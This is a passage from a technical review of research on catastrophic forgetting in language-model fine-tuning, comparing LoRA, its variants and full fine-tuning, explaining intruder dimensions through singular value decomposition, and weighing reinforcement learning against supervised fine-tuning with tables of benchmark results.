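The study also compared LoRA with two common ways of restraining a network. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some of the links between tokens during training. Adding either one, at two strengths, to full fine-tuning on the programming questions made little difference to how much the model learned or forgot, except that the runs with weight decay got worse at eight and sixteen epochs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as these models and forgot less.

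Weight decay and dropout are a fairly easy comparison for LoRA, because neither is designed to preserve prior abilities. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than their starting values, and dropout is meant to prevent overfitting. The result doesn't show how LoRA compares with replay or with a penalty on moving away from the starting model.

LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. In 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the starting model produced the most distinct programs, the LoRA model fewer, and the fully fine-tuned model the fewest. This is a rough measure because programs that differed only in formatting were counted as distinct.

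### A model that had little to forget

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much larger difference in forgetting. Pandey trained BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text, on four tasks in a row: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on an earlier task from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence.

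Over five runs with different random seeds, forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8. The fully fine-tuned model was still more accurate at the end, averaging 64.5 percent compared with 59.5 percent for LoRA.

We can estimate from these numbers how much each model had learned in the first place. Three of the four tasks had time to suffer forgetting, so the average accuracy just after training on each task was roughly

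accuracy after training = final accuracy + (3/4) × average forgetting

This gives 79.4 percent for full fine-tuning and 60.0 percent for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer on the validation sets of these four tasks would also score about 60 percent on average, so the LoRA models had probably learned almost nothing that they could later forget.

The likely cause is the learning rate. Pandey used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, which is normal for full fine-tuning of BERT but low for LoRA. The adapters were also small and covered only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Repeating the experiment with RoBERTa, a similar model, gave almost the same pattern. Full fine-tuning produced 24.2 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 64.8 percent, compared with 1.7 points and 59.3 percent for LoRA.

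An extension to six tasks supports the same conclusion. LoRA's forgetting still averaged only 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC fell by about 36 points. About 68 percent of the MRPC validation pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 37 points.

The study also includes elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. At its strongest setting, forgetting was 15.5 points, far more than with LoRA, but final accuracy was 67.0 percent, the highest of the three methods. Those runs used different seeds. LoRA had the least forgetting of the three but also the lowest final accuracy.

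The study is also weak evidence about large language models, because it tests small classifiers and measures forgetting of tasks learned in earlier rounds of fine-tuning. The usual concern is forgetting of abilities from pretraining. Pandey suggests that LoRA protects old tasks mainly by freezing most of the network, since training only the final classifier caused similarly little forgetting (3.1 points). But here too, forgetting may have been low because the model failed to learn the new tasks.

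### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines examined when LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the target task. Their starting point is that a large model may have a terabit of weights, while a fine-tuning dataset may hold only a gigabit or a megabit of information. A small adapter should have room for that. The conditions, which chrisg777's notes on the post list briefly, are these:

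- The dataset is small or medium-sized, or the training is reinforcement learning with a policy gradient.
- The adapters cover the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and not only the attention layers.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.
- The batches are not too large. LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning from large batches, and a higher rank doesn't help.

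Reinforcement learning is on the list because it supplies little information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token.

The results of Biderman and colleagues mostly fit this account. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on 73 million tokens of programming questions, but in continued pretraining it fell further behind as training went on towards 20 billion tokens. Adapters on the attention layers alone also did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on Qwen3-4B, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning with little data in both SFT and reinforcement learning, again with a best learning rate about ten times higher.

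Pandey's setup used the same learning rate for both methods and put adapters only in the attention layers, so it met neither of the conditions that a user can most easily control. But meeting all the conditions only ensures that LoRA learns enough for a fair comparison, not that it forgets less. In the matched runs on Llama-2-7B, the results on forgetting differed between code and maths.

### LoRA and its variants

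Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often claiming that they learn more. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of them in more than 3,000 runs for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They concluded that ordinary LoRA with well-chosen settings matches or beats most of the variants, and that the learning rate matters more than any other setting. If task scores are so similar, how much the model retains becomes a more useful basis for choosing between methods.

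Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six such methods on both counts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 maths problems or 20,000 programming examples, training roughly the same number of parameters with each method. They tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, chose one for each method using separate development data, and ran every setting with three seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss per token on 200 Wikipedia documents.

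The table gives mean results for Llama. The maths results use the middle of three adapter sizes, and the programming results use the only size. The strongest and weakest "directions" are those in which the original weight matrix stretches its input most and least. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems with strengthened tests. Scores are percentages.

| Method | What training changes | GSM8K | Rise in loss, maths | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss, code |
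|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adds a low-rank matrix | 71.65 | 0.0372 | 36.99 | 54.76 | 0.0107 |
| DoRA | As LoRA, but learns the length of each row separately | 70.91 | 0.0394 | 37.80 | 56.08 | 0.0135 |
| MiLoRA | As LoRA, but starts from the weakest directions | 71.06 | 0.0685 | 37.80 | 54.06 | 0.0226 |
| PiSSA | As LoRA, but starts from the strongest directions | 69.98 | 0.1521 | 40.45 | 53.88 | 0.0430 |
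| OFT | Multiplies the weights by a rotation | 71.34 | 0.0740 | 39.02 | 54.41 | 0.0250 |
| HRA | Multiplies the weights by a series of reflections | 70.31 | 0.0521 | 35.57 | 55.64 | 0.0151 |

On maths, the methods' scores are within 1.7 points of one another, but PiSSA's rise in loss is four times LoRA's. The typical token of Wikipedia text became about 4 percent less likely after LoRA and about 14 percent less likely after PiSSA. On programming, PiSSA had the highest HumanEval+ score, so it may have forgotten more partly because it learned more. That can't explain the maths result, because PiSSA scored lowest there.

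Across both models, LoRA had the lowest mean forgetting in four of six maths settings and both programming settings. PiSSA had the highest in three of the maths settings and both programming settings. DoRA often scored a little higher than LoRA, including in all four programming comparisons, but usually forgot slightly more. The ranking also held in a stricter check, in which Li and colleagues chose the learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third. LoRA forgot least in 8 of 12 settings under this check, compared with 9 of 12 before, counting four additional settings with an image generator.

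The Qwen results deserve less weight. Programming training with LoRA raised Qwen's HumanEval+ score by only about one point, from 51.22 to 52.24, and the other methods raised it by similar or smaller amounts. When training barely affects the score, choosing a learning rate by score is close to arbitrary, but the choice can still have a large effect on forgetting. On maths, the selection procedure chose a rate of 10⁻³ for the smallest LoRA adapter and 10⁻⁵ for the middle one. Their GSM8K scores were nearly the same, at 83.07 and 83.22 percent, but their losses rose by 0.0237 and 0.0020. The small adapter forgot more than any other method of its size, and the middle one forgot least. When several rates give similar scores, it would make more sense to pick the one that causes the least forgetting.

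The study supports choosing plain LoRA over PiSSA when retention matters, but it has no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning on these models.

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the methods differently. This benchmark measures target performance and general abilities after training on maths or medicine. Every method tested showed a trade-off between the two, and OFT's was often strong for a given number of trained parameters. Three of the researchers also helped to develop OFT. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark used one learning rate for all methods in SFT and a single run per setting. A shared rate can favour some methods over others, so the comparison with separately tuned rates is the better guide to how LoRA and OFT differ.

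The two studies partly agree. With the largest adapters on Llama, Li and colleagues also found that OFT forgot least. Its loss rose by 0.0366 and LoRA's by 0.0486, while their GSM8K scores were similar, at 71.75 and 71.90 percent. At the middle size, though, OFT forgot twice as much as LoRA, and its selected learning rate was three times higher than at the largest size.

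## Why do low-rank updates sometimes protect old abilities and sometimes damage them?

LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. This sometimes comes with better retention and sometimes doesn't. To see why, we need to know which directions a method changes and how strongly, which researchers usually measure with the singular value decomposition (SVD).

### Directions in a weight matrix

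A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. It takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and sends the result along u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the components are listed from strongest to weakest.

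For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 3) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 0). Its first component therefore has input direction (1, 0), output direction (0, 1) and strength 3, and its second has input direction (0, 1), output direction (1, 0) and strength 1. The input (1, 1) passes through both components and comes out as (1, 3).

The rank of a matrix is the number of components with a strength above zero, which is 2 here. Because many components can be very weak, researchers often count how many of the strongest components are needed to reach 90 percent of the "variance", the sum of the squared strengths. In the example, the squares are 9 and 1, so the first component alone reaches 90 percent.

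### Why rank is a poor guide to retention

The simplest explanation for why LoRA forgets less is that it changes the weights in fewer directions. A rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs depends on at most 16 input directions, so any input at right angles to all of them produces exactly the same output as before. If the old abilities depend mostly on other directions, they should survive.

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many more directions than LoRA does. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on code, the change from full fine-tuning had a rank, measured as the number of components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance, 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. The rank was already that high at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, and it grew with more training. It was higher in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers,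 and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

But rank doesn't measure the size of a change. Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of strengths, so a high-rank change can be nearly harmless. A rank-one change can do a lot of damage. For example, removing the first component of the small matrix above is a rank-one change, and it changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (0, 3) to (0, 0).

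Rank alone doesn't explain the retention results. At rank 256, LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but only about as much when trained on maths. Biderman and colleagues analysed rank only for continued pretraining on code, and they note that full fine-tuning might make lower-rank changes when trained on question-answer pairs. They add that low-rank solutions may exist even where full fine-tuning doesn't find them.

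### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA often adds strong components that point in new directions, which they call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the strong components already there.

They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

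maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the starting matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. To count intruders, they compute the SVD of the matrix before and after fine-tuning, take the ten strongest components afterwards, and compare the output direction of each with every output direction from before. They then add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

In a space with many dimensions, a vector can have low cosine similarity with every old direction even when those directions together span the space, because it can have a small part along each of them. A vector with equal parts along n orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 for two directions but only 0.016 for 4,096.

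Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama-2-7B models trained by Biderman and colleagues, some instruction-tuned Llama-7B models, and RoBERTa-base models that they trained themselves on six classification tasks. LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest components, even at loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths also produced none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

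The programming questions are an exception. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest components in those Llama-2-7B models, LoRA and full fine-tuning had very similar numbers of intruders. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the programming questions are also where the two methods differed most in retention.

Part of the cause seems to be LoRA's structure. Adding a strong component in a random direction to a large matrix is enough to create an intruder, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to each of the old ones. LoRA also forms its update by multiplying two matrices, which tends to make the update's strong components stronger relative to its weak ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues set all the singular values of the randomly initialized matrix to 1, froze it, and trained only the other matrix. The number of strong intruders dropped sharply.

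### How settings change LoRA's forgetting

After fine-tuning on each of the six tasks, RoBERTa had forgotten less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Forgetting here means the rise in a form of prediction loss on text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. On four of the tasks, the LoRA models' accuracies were within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning, so LoRA didn't forget less there just because it learned less. On the other two, both commonsense tasks, the accuracy gap reached 3.7 points for the rank-64 adapter.

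But LoRA's advantage depended on the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters at several rates on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models reached similar accuracies after five epochs, but those trained at higher rates had more intruders and forgot more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The comparison included only one full fine-tuning run, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare if each used the rate that best balanced its learning and forgetting.

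The scaling constant α also mattered. With α set to twice the rank, high-rank adapters on RoBERTa had few or no intruders. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had them and forgot more, although they scored about as well on the tasks. Their updates also used fewer directions, and an adapter of rank 768 had an effective rank (an estimate of how many directions an update uses) consistently below 50. The learning rate may explain some of these differences. In their main runs, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate constant. If they did the same here, the rank-64 adapter had a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with the larger α and 3 × 10⁻⁴ with the smaller one.

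The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the MNLI runs and 0.59 across the Llama-2-7B models. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with task accuracy in either set. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that a developer with two equally accurate models should choose the one with fewer intruders, since counting them requires no test data. With a correlation of 0.59, the count is a useful hint for a large model, but it can't replace a retention test.

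### Weakening the intruders

A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders after training. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with strength σ and directions u and v, and rescaled it:

W(new) = W0 + ΔW + (λ − 1) σ uvᵀ

Here ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. The component is unchanged at λ = 1 and removed at λ = 0. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B as percentage changes from the unedited model. "Forgetting" is how much fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining-like text.

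| Training data | LoRA rank | Task score, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task score, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Programming questions | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

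Slightly weakening the intruders undid some of the forgetting in every model, with little loss of accuracy. In RoBERTa, trained at rank 8 to detect duplicate questions, a λ of 0.7 removed 33 percent of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Stronger edits sometimes hurt performance on the new task more. At rank 16 on maths, reducing the intruders to 30 percent of their strength lowered the task score by 15 percent, probably because a small adapter has few other components to store what it has learned. The reduction in forgetting also varied. At rank 256 on the programming questions, the same edit removed only 13 percent of the forgetting, so most of it must have come from something else, such as weaker intruders or changes to the old components.

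As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a neighbouring component that was already in the starting model. Forgetting rose and accuracy fell, so the benefit of weakening intruders doesn't come from weakening just any strong component. But the starting model relies on that neighbouring component, so weakening it was likely to do harm. A stricter control would shrink LoRA's whole update until forgetting fell as much as it did when the intruders were weakened, then compare the task scores. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but weaker evidence that they are worse than the rest of the update.

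### Training on one task after another

Intruders can also build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, adding each task's LoRA update to the weights before starting a new adapter. They retrained the final classifier for each old task before testing it, so the test measured what the rest of the network had kept.

LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then forgot earlier tasks faster at every rank. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, did worst. Each new task added more intruders, whereas full fine-tuning kept the original structure largely intact. Pandey found the opposite, that LoRA forgot very little over a sequence of tasks, but LoRA had probably learned very little there to begin with. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of combining them.

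### A case where LoRA learned less and forgot more

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, report a clear counterexample in a much larger model. They wanted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to learn 178 official guidelines from Brazil's public health system. Other language models rewrote the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. A single generator model produced one version of the dataset, with about 18 million tokens, and four generators produced another with about 70 million.

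They continued pretraining on each version in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with 50 percent replay. The replayed text came from FineWeb, a collection of mostly English web pages that stood in for Qwen's original training data.

Abonizio and colleagues measured learning with two tests. In HealthBench-BR, the model judges whether clinical statements are true or false, so guessing scores about 50 percent. In PCDT-QA, it answers open questions, and another language model marks the answers. They measured forgetting with three medical tests in Portuguese (HealthQA-BR, DrBode and MedPT), a set of Brazilian university entrance questions (BLUEX), and IFEval, which tests instruction following. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the average of the five forgetting tests.

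| Data | Method | HealthBench-BR | PCDT-QA | IFEval | HealthQA-BR | DrBode | MedPT | BLUEX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 59.4 | 27.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| 1 generator | Full | 69.6 | 66.3 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 56.4 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| | LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 71.1 | 62.8 |
| | Full with replay | 63.8 | 65.6 | 77.1 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
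| 4 generators | Full | 71.1 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| | LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 58.3 | 52.1 | 68.9 | 61.1 |
| | Full with replay | 69.2 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 65.7 | 59.2 | 54.0 | 73.2 | 64.3 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on all seven tests with both datasets. The runs with one generator are the more informative comparison because the two methods learned almost the same amount, with LoRA 2.4 points behind on one target test and 1.1 on the other. But LoRA lost an average of 6.0 points across the forgetting tests, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9.

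Instruction following declined most. LoRA lost 11.1 points on IFEval with one generator and 14.1 with four, compared with 3.9 and 10.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also lost more on the other four tests, averaging losses of 4.7 points with one generator and 6.1 with four, compared with 1.5 and 3.3 for full fine-tuning.

Replay improved average retention over plain full fine-tuning by only 0.5 points with one generator and 0.2 with four. It also reduced learning, by 5.8 points on HealthBench-BR with the smaller dataset and 6.3 on PCDT-QA with the larger one. English web pages may be a poor choice for protecting medical knowledge in Portuguese, as Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge.

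We can't tell whether LoRA had good settings. The paper gives a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for continued pretraining, but it doesn't give the rank, α or learning rate for the LoRA runs or report a search over them. It gives a rank of 32 and an α of 64 only for a later stage of reinforcement learning. If LoRA used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, that rate was probably too low, which would explain why LoRA learned less. But a low learning rate should normally reduce forgetting too. A learning rate that was too high, or a poor choice of α, could explain both the weaker learning and the forgetting. The study is therefore good evidence that LoRA doesn't guarantee retention, but weak evidence that full fine-tuning would do better if both methods had well-chosen settings.

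Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions caused the extra forgetting and may overlap with the weights that support instruction following. This is plausible, but they didn't count these dimensions or try weakening them.

The study also used a different starting model and different tests from the Llama-2-7B experiments, and either difference could matter. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already followed instructions, whereas Llama-2-7B had only been through pretraining and had little of that ability to lose. Biderman and colleagues measured retention with multiple-choice questions scored by probability, which wouldn't show whether a model had stopped following instructions, so LoRA could do well on those questions and still do badly on a test of instruction following.

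### Putting the old components back

If new directions cause forgetting, a method that preserves the structure of the weights might reduce it. This is part of the reasoning behind OFT, which rotates the weights and so leaves all their singular values unchanged. Li and colleagues tested the idea on the models from their comparison of six adapter methods.

They found that the other methods hardly change the singular values either. In theory, a small random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns changes the singular values by only about 1/√4096, or 1.6 percent, of the update's total size. Nearly all of the update rotates the singular directions. With the largest adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured share for singular values was 3 to 4 percent for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA and about 11 percent for MiLoRA. When Li and colleagues restored the old singular values and kept the new directions,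 maths accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

This doesn't contradict the intruder experiments, because putting the old values back leaves an intruder strong. The values are assigned by rank, so the third-strongest component gets the strength that the third-strongest had before, even if it now points in a new direction.

Preserving the structure didn't reliably improve retention. Li and colleagues also measured hyperspherical energy, which describes how the rows of a matrix are spread over different directions and which OFT is designed to preserve. On Llama, PiSSA's largest adapter changed this energy less than LoRA's did but caused more forgetting, raising the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.065 per token, compared with 0.049 for LoRA.

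They then restored the directions as well. They sorted the components into a top, a middle and a tail group by their original strength, and put one group at a time back to its starting state:

W(restored) = Σ (old strength × old directions), over the chosen group, + Σ (old strength × new directions), over the rest

The table shows the effect of restoring the top group after maths training with the largest adapters. Accuracy is measured in percentage points on 1,000 grade-school problems held back for development. A negative change in loss means less forgetting.

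| Method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Loss, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −1.0 | −0.003 | −27.4 | −0.025 |
| DoRA | −0.2 | −0.003 | −27.0 | −0.023 |
| MiLoRA | 0.0 | −0.004 | −5.8 | −0.049 |
| PiSSA | −87.3 | −0.011 | −71.2 | −0.063 |
| OFT | +1.0 | −0.007 | −19.0 | −0.034 |
| HRA | −77.6 | −0.003 | −11.1 | −0.089 |

For every method, restoring the top group reduced forgetting more than restoring either of the others. For LoRA on Llama, it removed about half of the rise in loss that training caused, whereas restoring the middle group increased the loss further. Restoring the top group helped most even in some cases where it changed the weights less than restoring another group did, so the size of the edit doesn't fully explain its effect. The same ordering appeared in an image generator that Li and colleagues adapted to draw a particular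 cat.

The loss of accuracy on the new task was much less predictable. On Qwen, restoring the top group barely affected LoRA, DoRA, MiLoRA or OFT, but PiSSA and HRA lost most of their accuracy. On Llama, LoRA lost 27 points and HRA only 11. The two models may differ partly because maths training changed Qwen less, so it had less to lose.

PiSSA's accuracy probably collapsed because its training starts from the strongest components, so restoring them undoes nearly everything it learned. On Llama, the edit also removed almost all of the forgetting, as we would expect if it nearly restored the starting model. Keeping only PiSSA's new top components and restoring everything else preserved its accuracy to within one point. No other method's gains were so consistently concentrated in one group of components.

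Restoring the top group is therefore a good way to find where forgetting occurs, but using it to repair the forgetting is risky. It replaces the new directions entirely, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues only weakened one component per matrix, which may be why their edits reduced accuracy so much less.

### What remains unexplained

Both sets of experiments link forgetting to changes in strong components, which helps explain why a low-rank update doesn't always protect old abilities. A small adapter trained with a high learning rate can add a strong new direction to every matrix it trains, and a sequence of adapters can add several. With a lower learning rate, the same adapter may change the strong components little and cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

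But intruders don't explain why full fine-tuning causes forgetting. Full fine-tuning adds almost no intruders to the strongest components, yet it caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six RoBERTa tasks and when Llama-2-7B was trained on code. Many small changes across thousands of directions could add up to a lot of forgetting, but neither study tests this. Li and colleagues didn't run full fine-tuning, so we don't know whether restoring the top components of a fully fine-tuned model would also help.

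It is also unclear why the type of data matters so much. If maths text causes little forgetting because it resembles what Llama saw in pretraining, rewritten clinical guidelines should also cause little, at least in a model that already reads Portuguese. Full fine-tuning with one generator fits that prediction fairly well, but LoRA's 6-point loss on the same text doesn't. Repeating those runs at several learning rates and counting the intruders in each would show whether LoRA itself or its setup caused the loss.

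## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In the first controlled comparisons, reinforcement learning (RL) caused far less forgetting than SFT, even where models learned the target task about equally well with both methods. Later experiments removed much of SFT's forgetting, and in one prominent case all of it, by using a lower learning rate and smaller batches. RL still causes less forgetting on some models and tasks.

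Harmon and colleagues compared finished models that differed in much more than the training method, so their comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. A better test is to train the same starting model with each method on the same prompts.

### The case for reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran such a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with three target tasks: maths problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and tool use, where the model must call the right software tool with the right inputs. For SFT, they used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the maths problems and GPT-4o's solutions to the chemistry questions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

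For SFT, they trained models with all 80 combinations of five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, four batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update), two training lengths and two learning-rate schedules. For RL, they used ten combinations of settings, with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. For each method, they kept the models within two points of the gain-retention frontier and fitted a curve through them. They measured retention as the average score on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

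As the RL models improved on the target task, their average score on the other benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models lost prior abilities as they learned. In maths, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss, but in chemistry and tool use the loss became steep only as SFT approached its highest target scores. Shenfeld and colleagues plot these trade-offs but give no table of scores, so the gap is hard to state in points. They also took an RL model and an SFT model with similar target accuracy and compared how each model's internal representations arrange random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

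Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 at 1B and 8B and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B and 7B. Their target tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number. They trained each model in three ways:

- SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
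- SFT on correct answers that the starting model itself had generated before training, which they call Self-SFT.
- GRPO, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

The paper measured forgetting on the two target tasks that the model hadn't been trained on, as well as on a maths benchmark and two safety tests. The table shows the drops for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm that uses the raw reward in place of GRPO's advantage.

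| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
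| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On MMLU, Llama learned more from GRPO than from SFT and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lowered its scores elsewhere by 38.5 points. The comparison is less clear for instruction following, because both models gained about 7 points more from SFT than from GRPO, and some of the forgetting under SFT may be a result of that extra learning.

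Self-SFT also caused a lot of forgetting. After MMLU training, the 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with ordinary SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. The Self-SFT answers were in the model's own style, so an unfamiliar writing style in the training answers can't be the whole cause of forgetting.

Some of these losses probably reflect changes in behaviour more than lost knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's, the 8B Llama model had a win rate of 41.6 percent before fine-tuning. Its win rate was 0.0 percent after SFT on Countdown and 42.0 percent after GRPO. A model that loses almost every comparison has probably stopped writing ordinary replies, but it may still have its earlier knowledge.

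### Fresh answers or negative examples?

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could protect prior abilities. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Lai and colleagues (2025) also reported that RL forgets less, but they credited the learning from negative examples, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested both explanations on the chemistry task with four training objectives:

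| | Uses wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | GRPO | 1–0 REINFORCE |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 0. Wrong answers then have no effect, and each update is an SFT step on correct answers that the model has just produced. SimPO works with pairs of a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, both from outside the model, and minimizes

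L = − log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) − 1)

where σ is the logistic function. This raises the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one's.

1–0 REINFORCE had about the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO had about the same trade-off as SFT. Where the answers came from therefore mattered much more than whether training included wrong ones.

The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues mostly agree. On MMLU, REINFORCE forgot as little as GRPO on both models and gained only somewhat less. Its low forgetting on Countdown is weaker evidence, because on Llama it gained only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. On instruction following, REINFORCE forgot more than twice as much as GRPO on Llama (7.7 points compared with 3.4), with almost the same gain. GRPO's advantage estimation may give some extra protection there, though far less than switching from SFT to RL does.

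GRPO generates new answers for every update, which is slow, but generating them less often may be enough to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues also tried Iterative-SFT, which generates answers at the start of each epoch, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. It differs from Self-SFT mainly in repeating the generation step as the model changes. They trained both Qwen models on instruction following and MMLU until Iterative-SFT matched the target score of ordinary SFT, and it forgot at most slightly more than GRPO. They also ran SFT on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run. This gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more, so answers from near the path the model would take under RL seem to be enough.

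A simple intuition for this is that SFT raises the probability of the given answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it. On-policy training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so it should cause less change in how the model writes.

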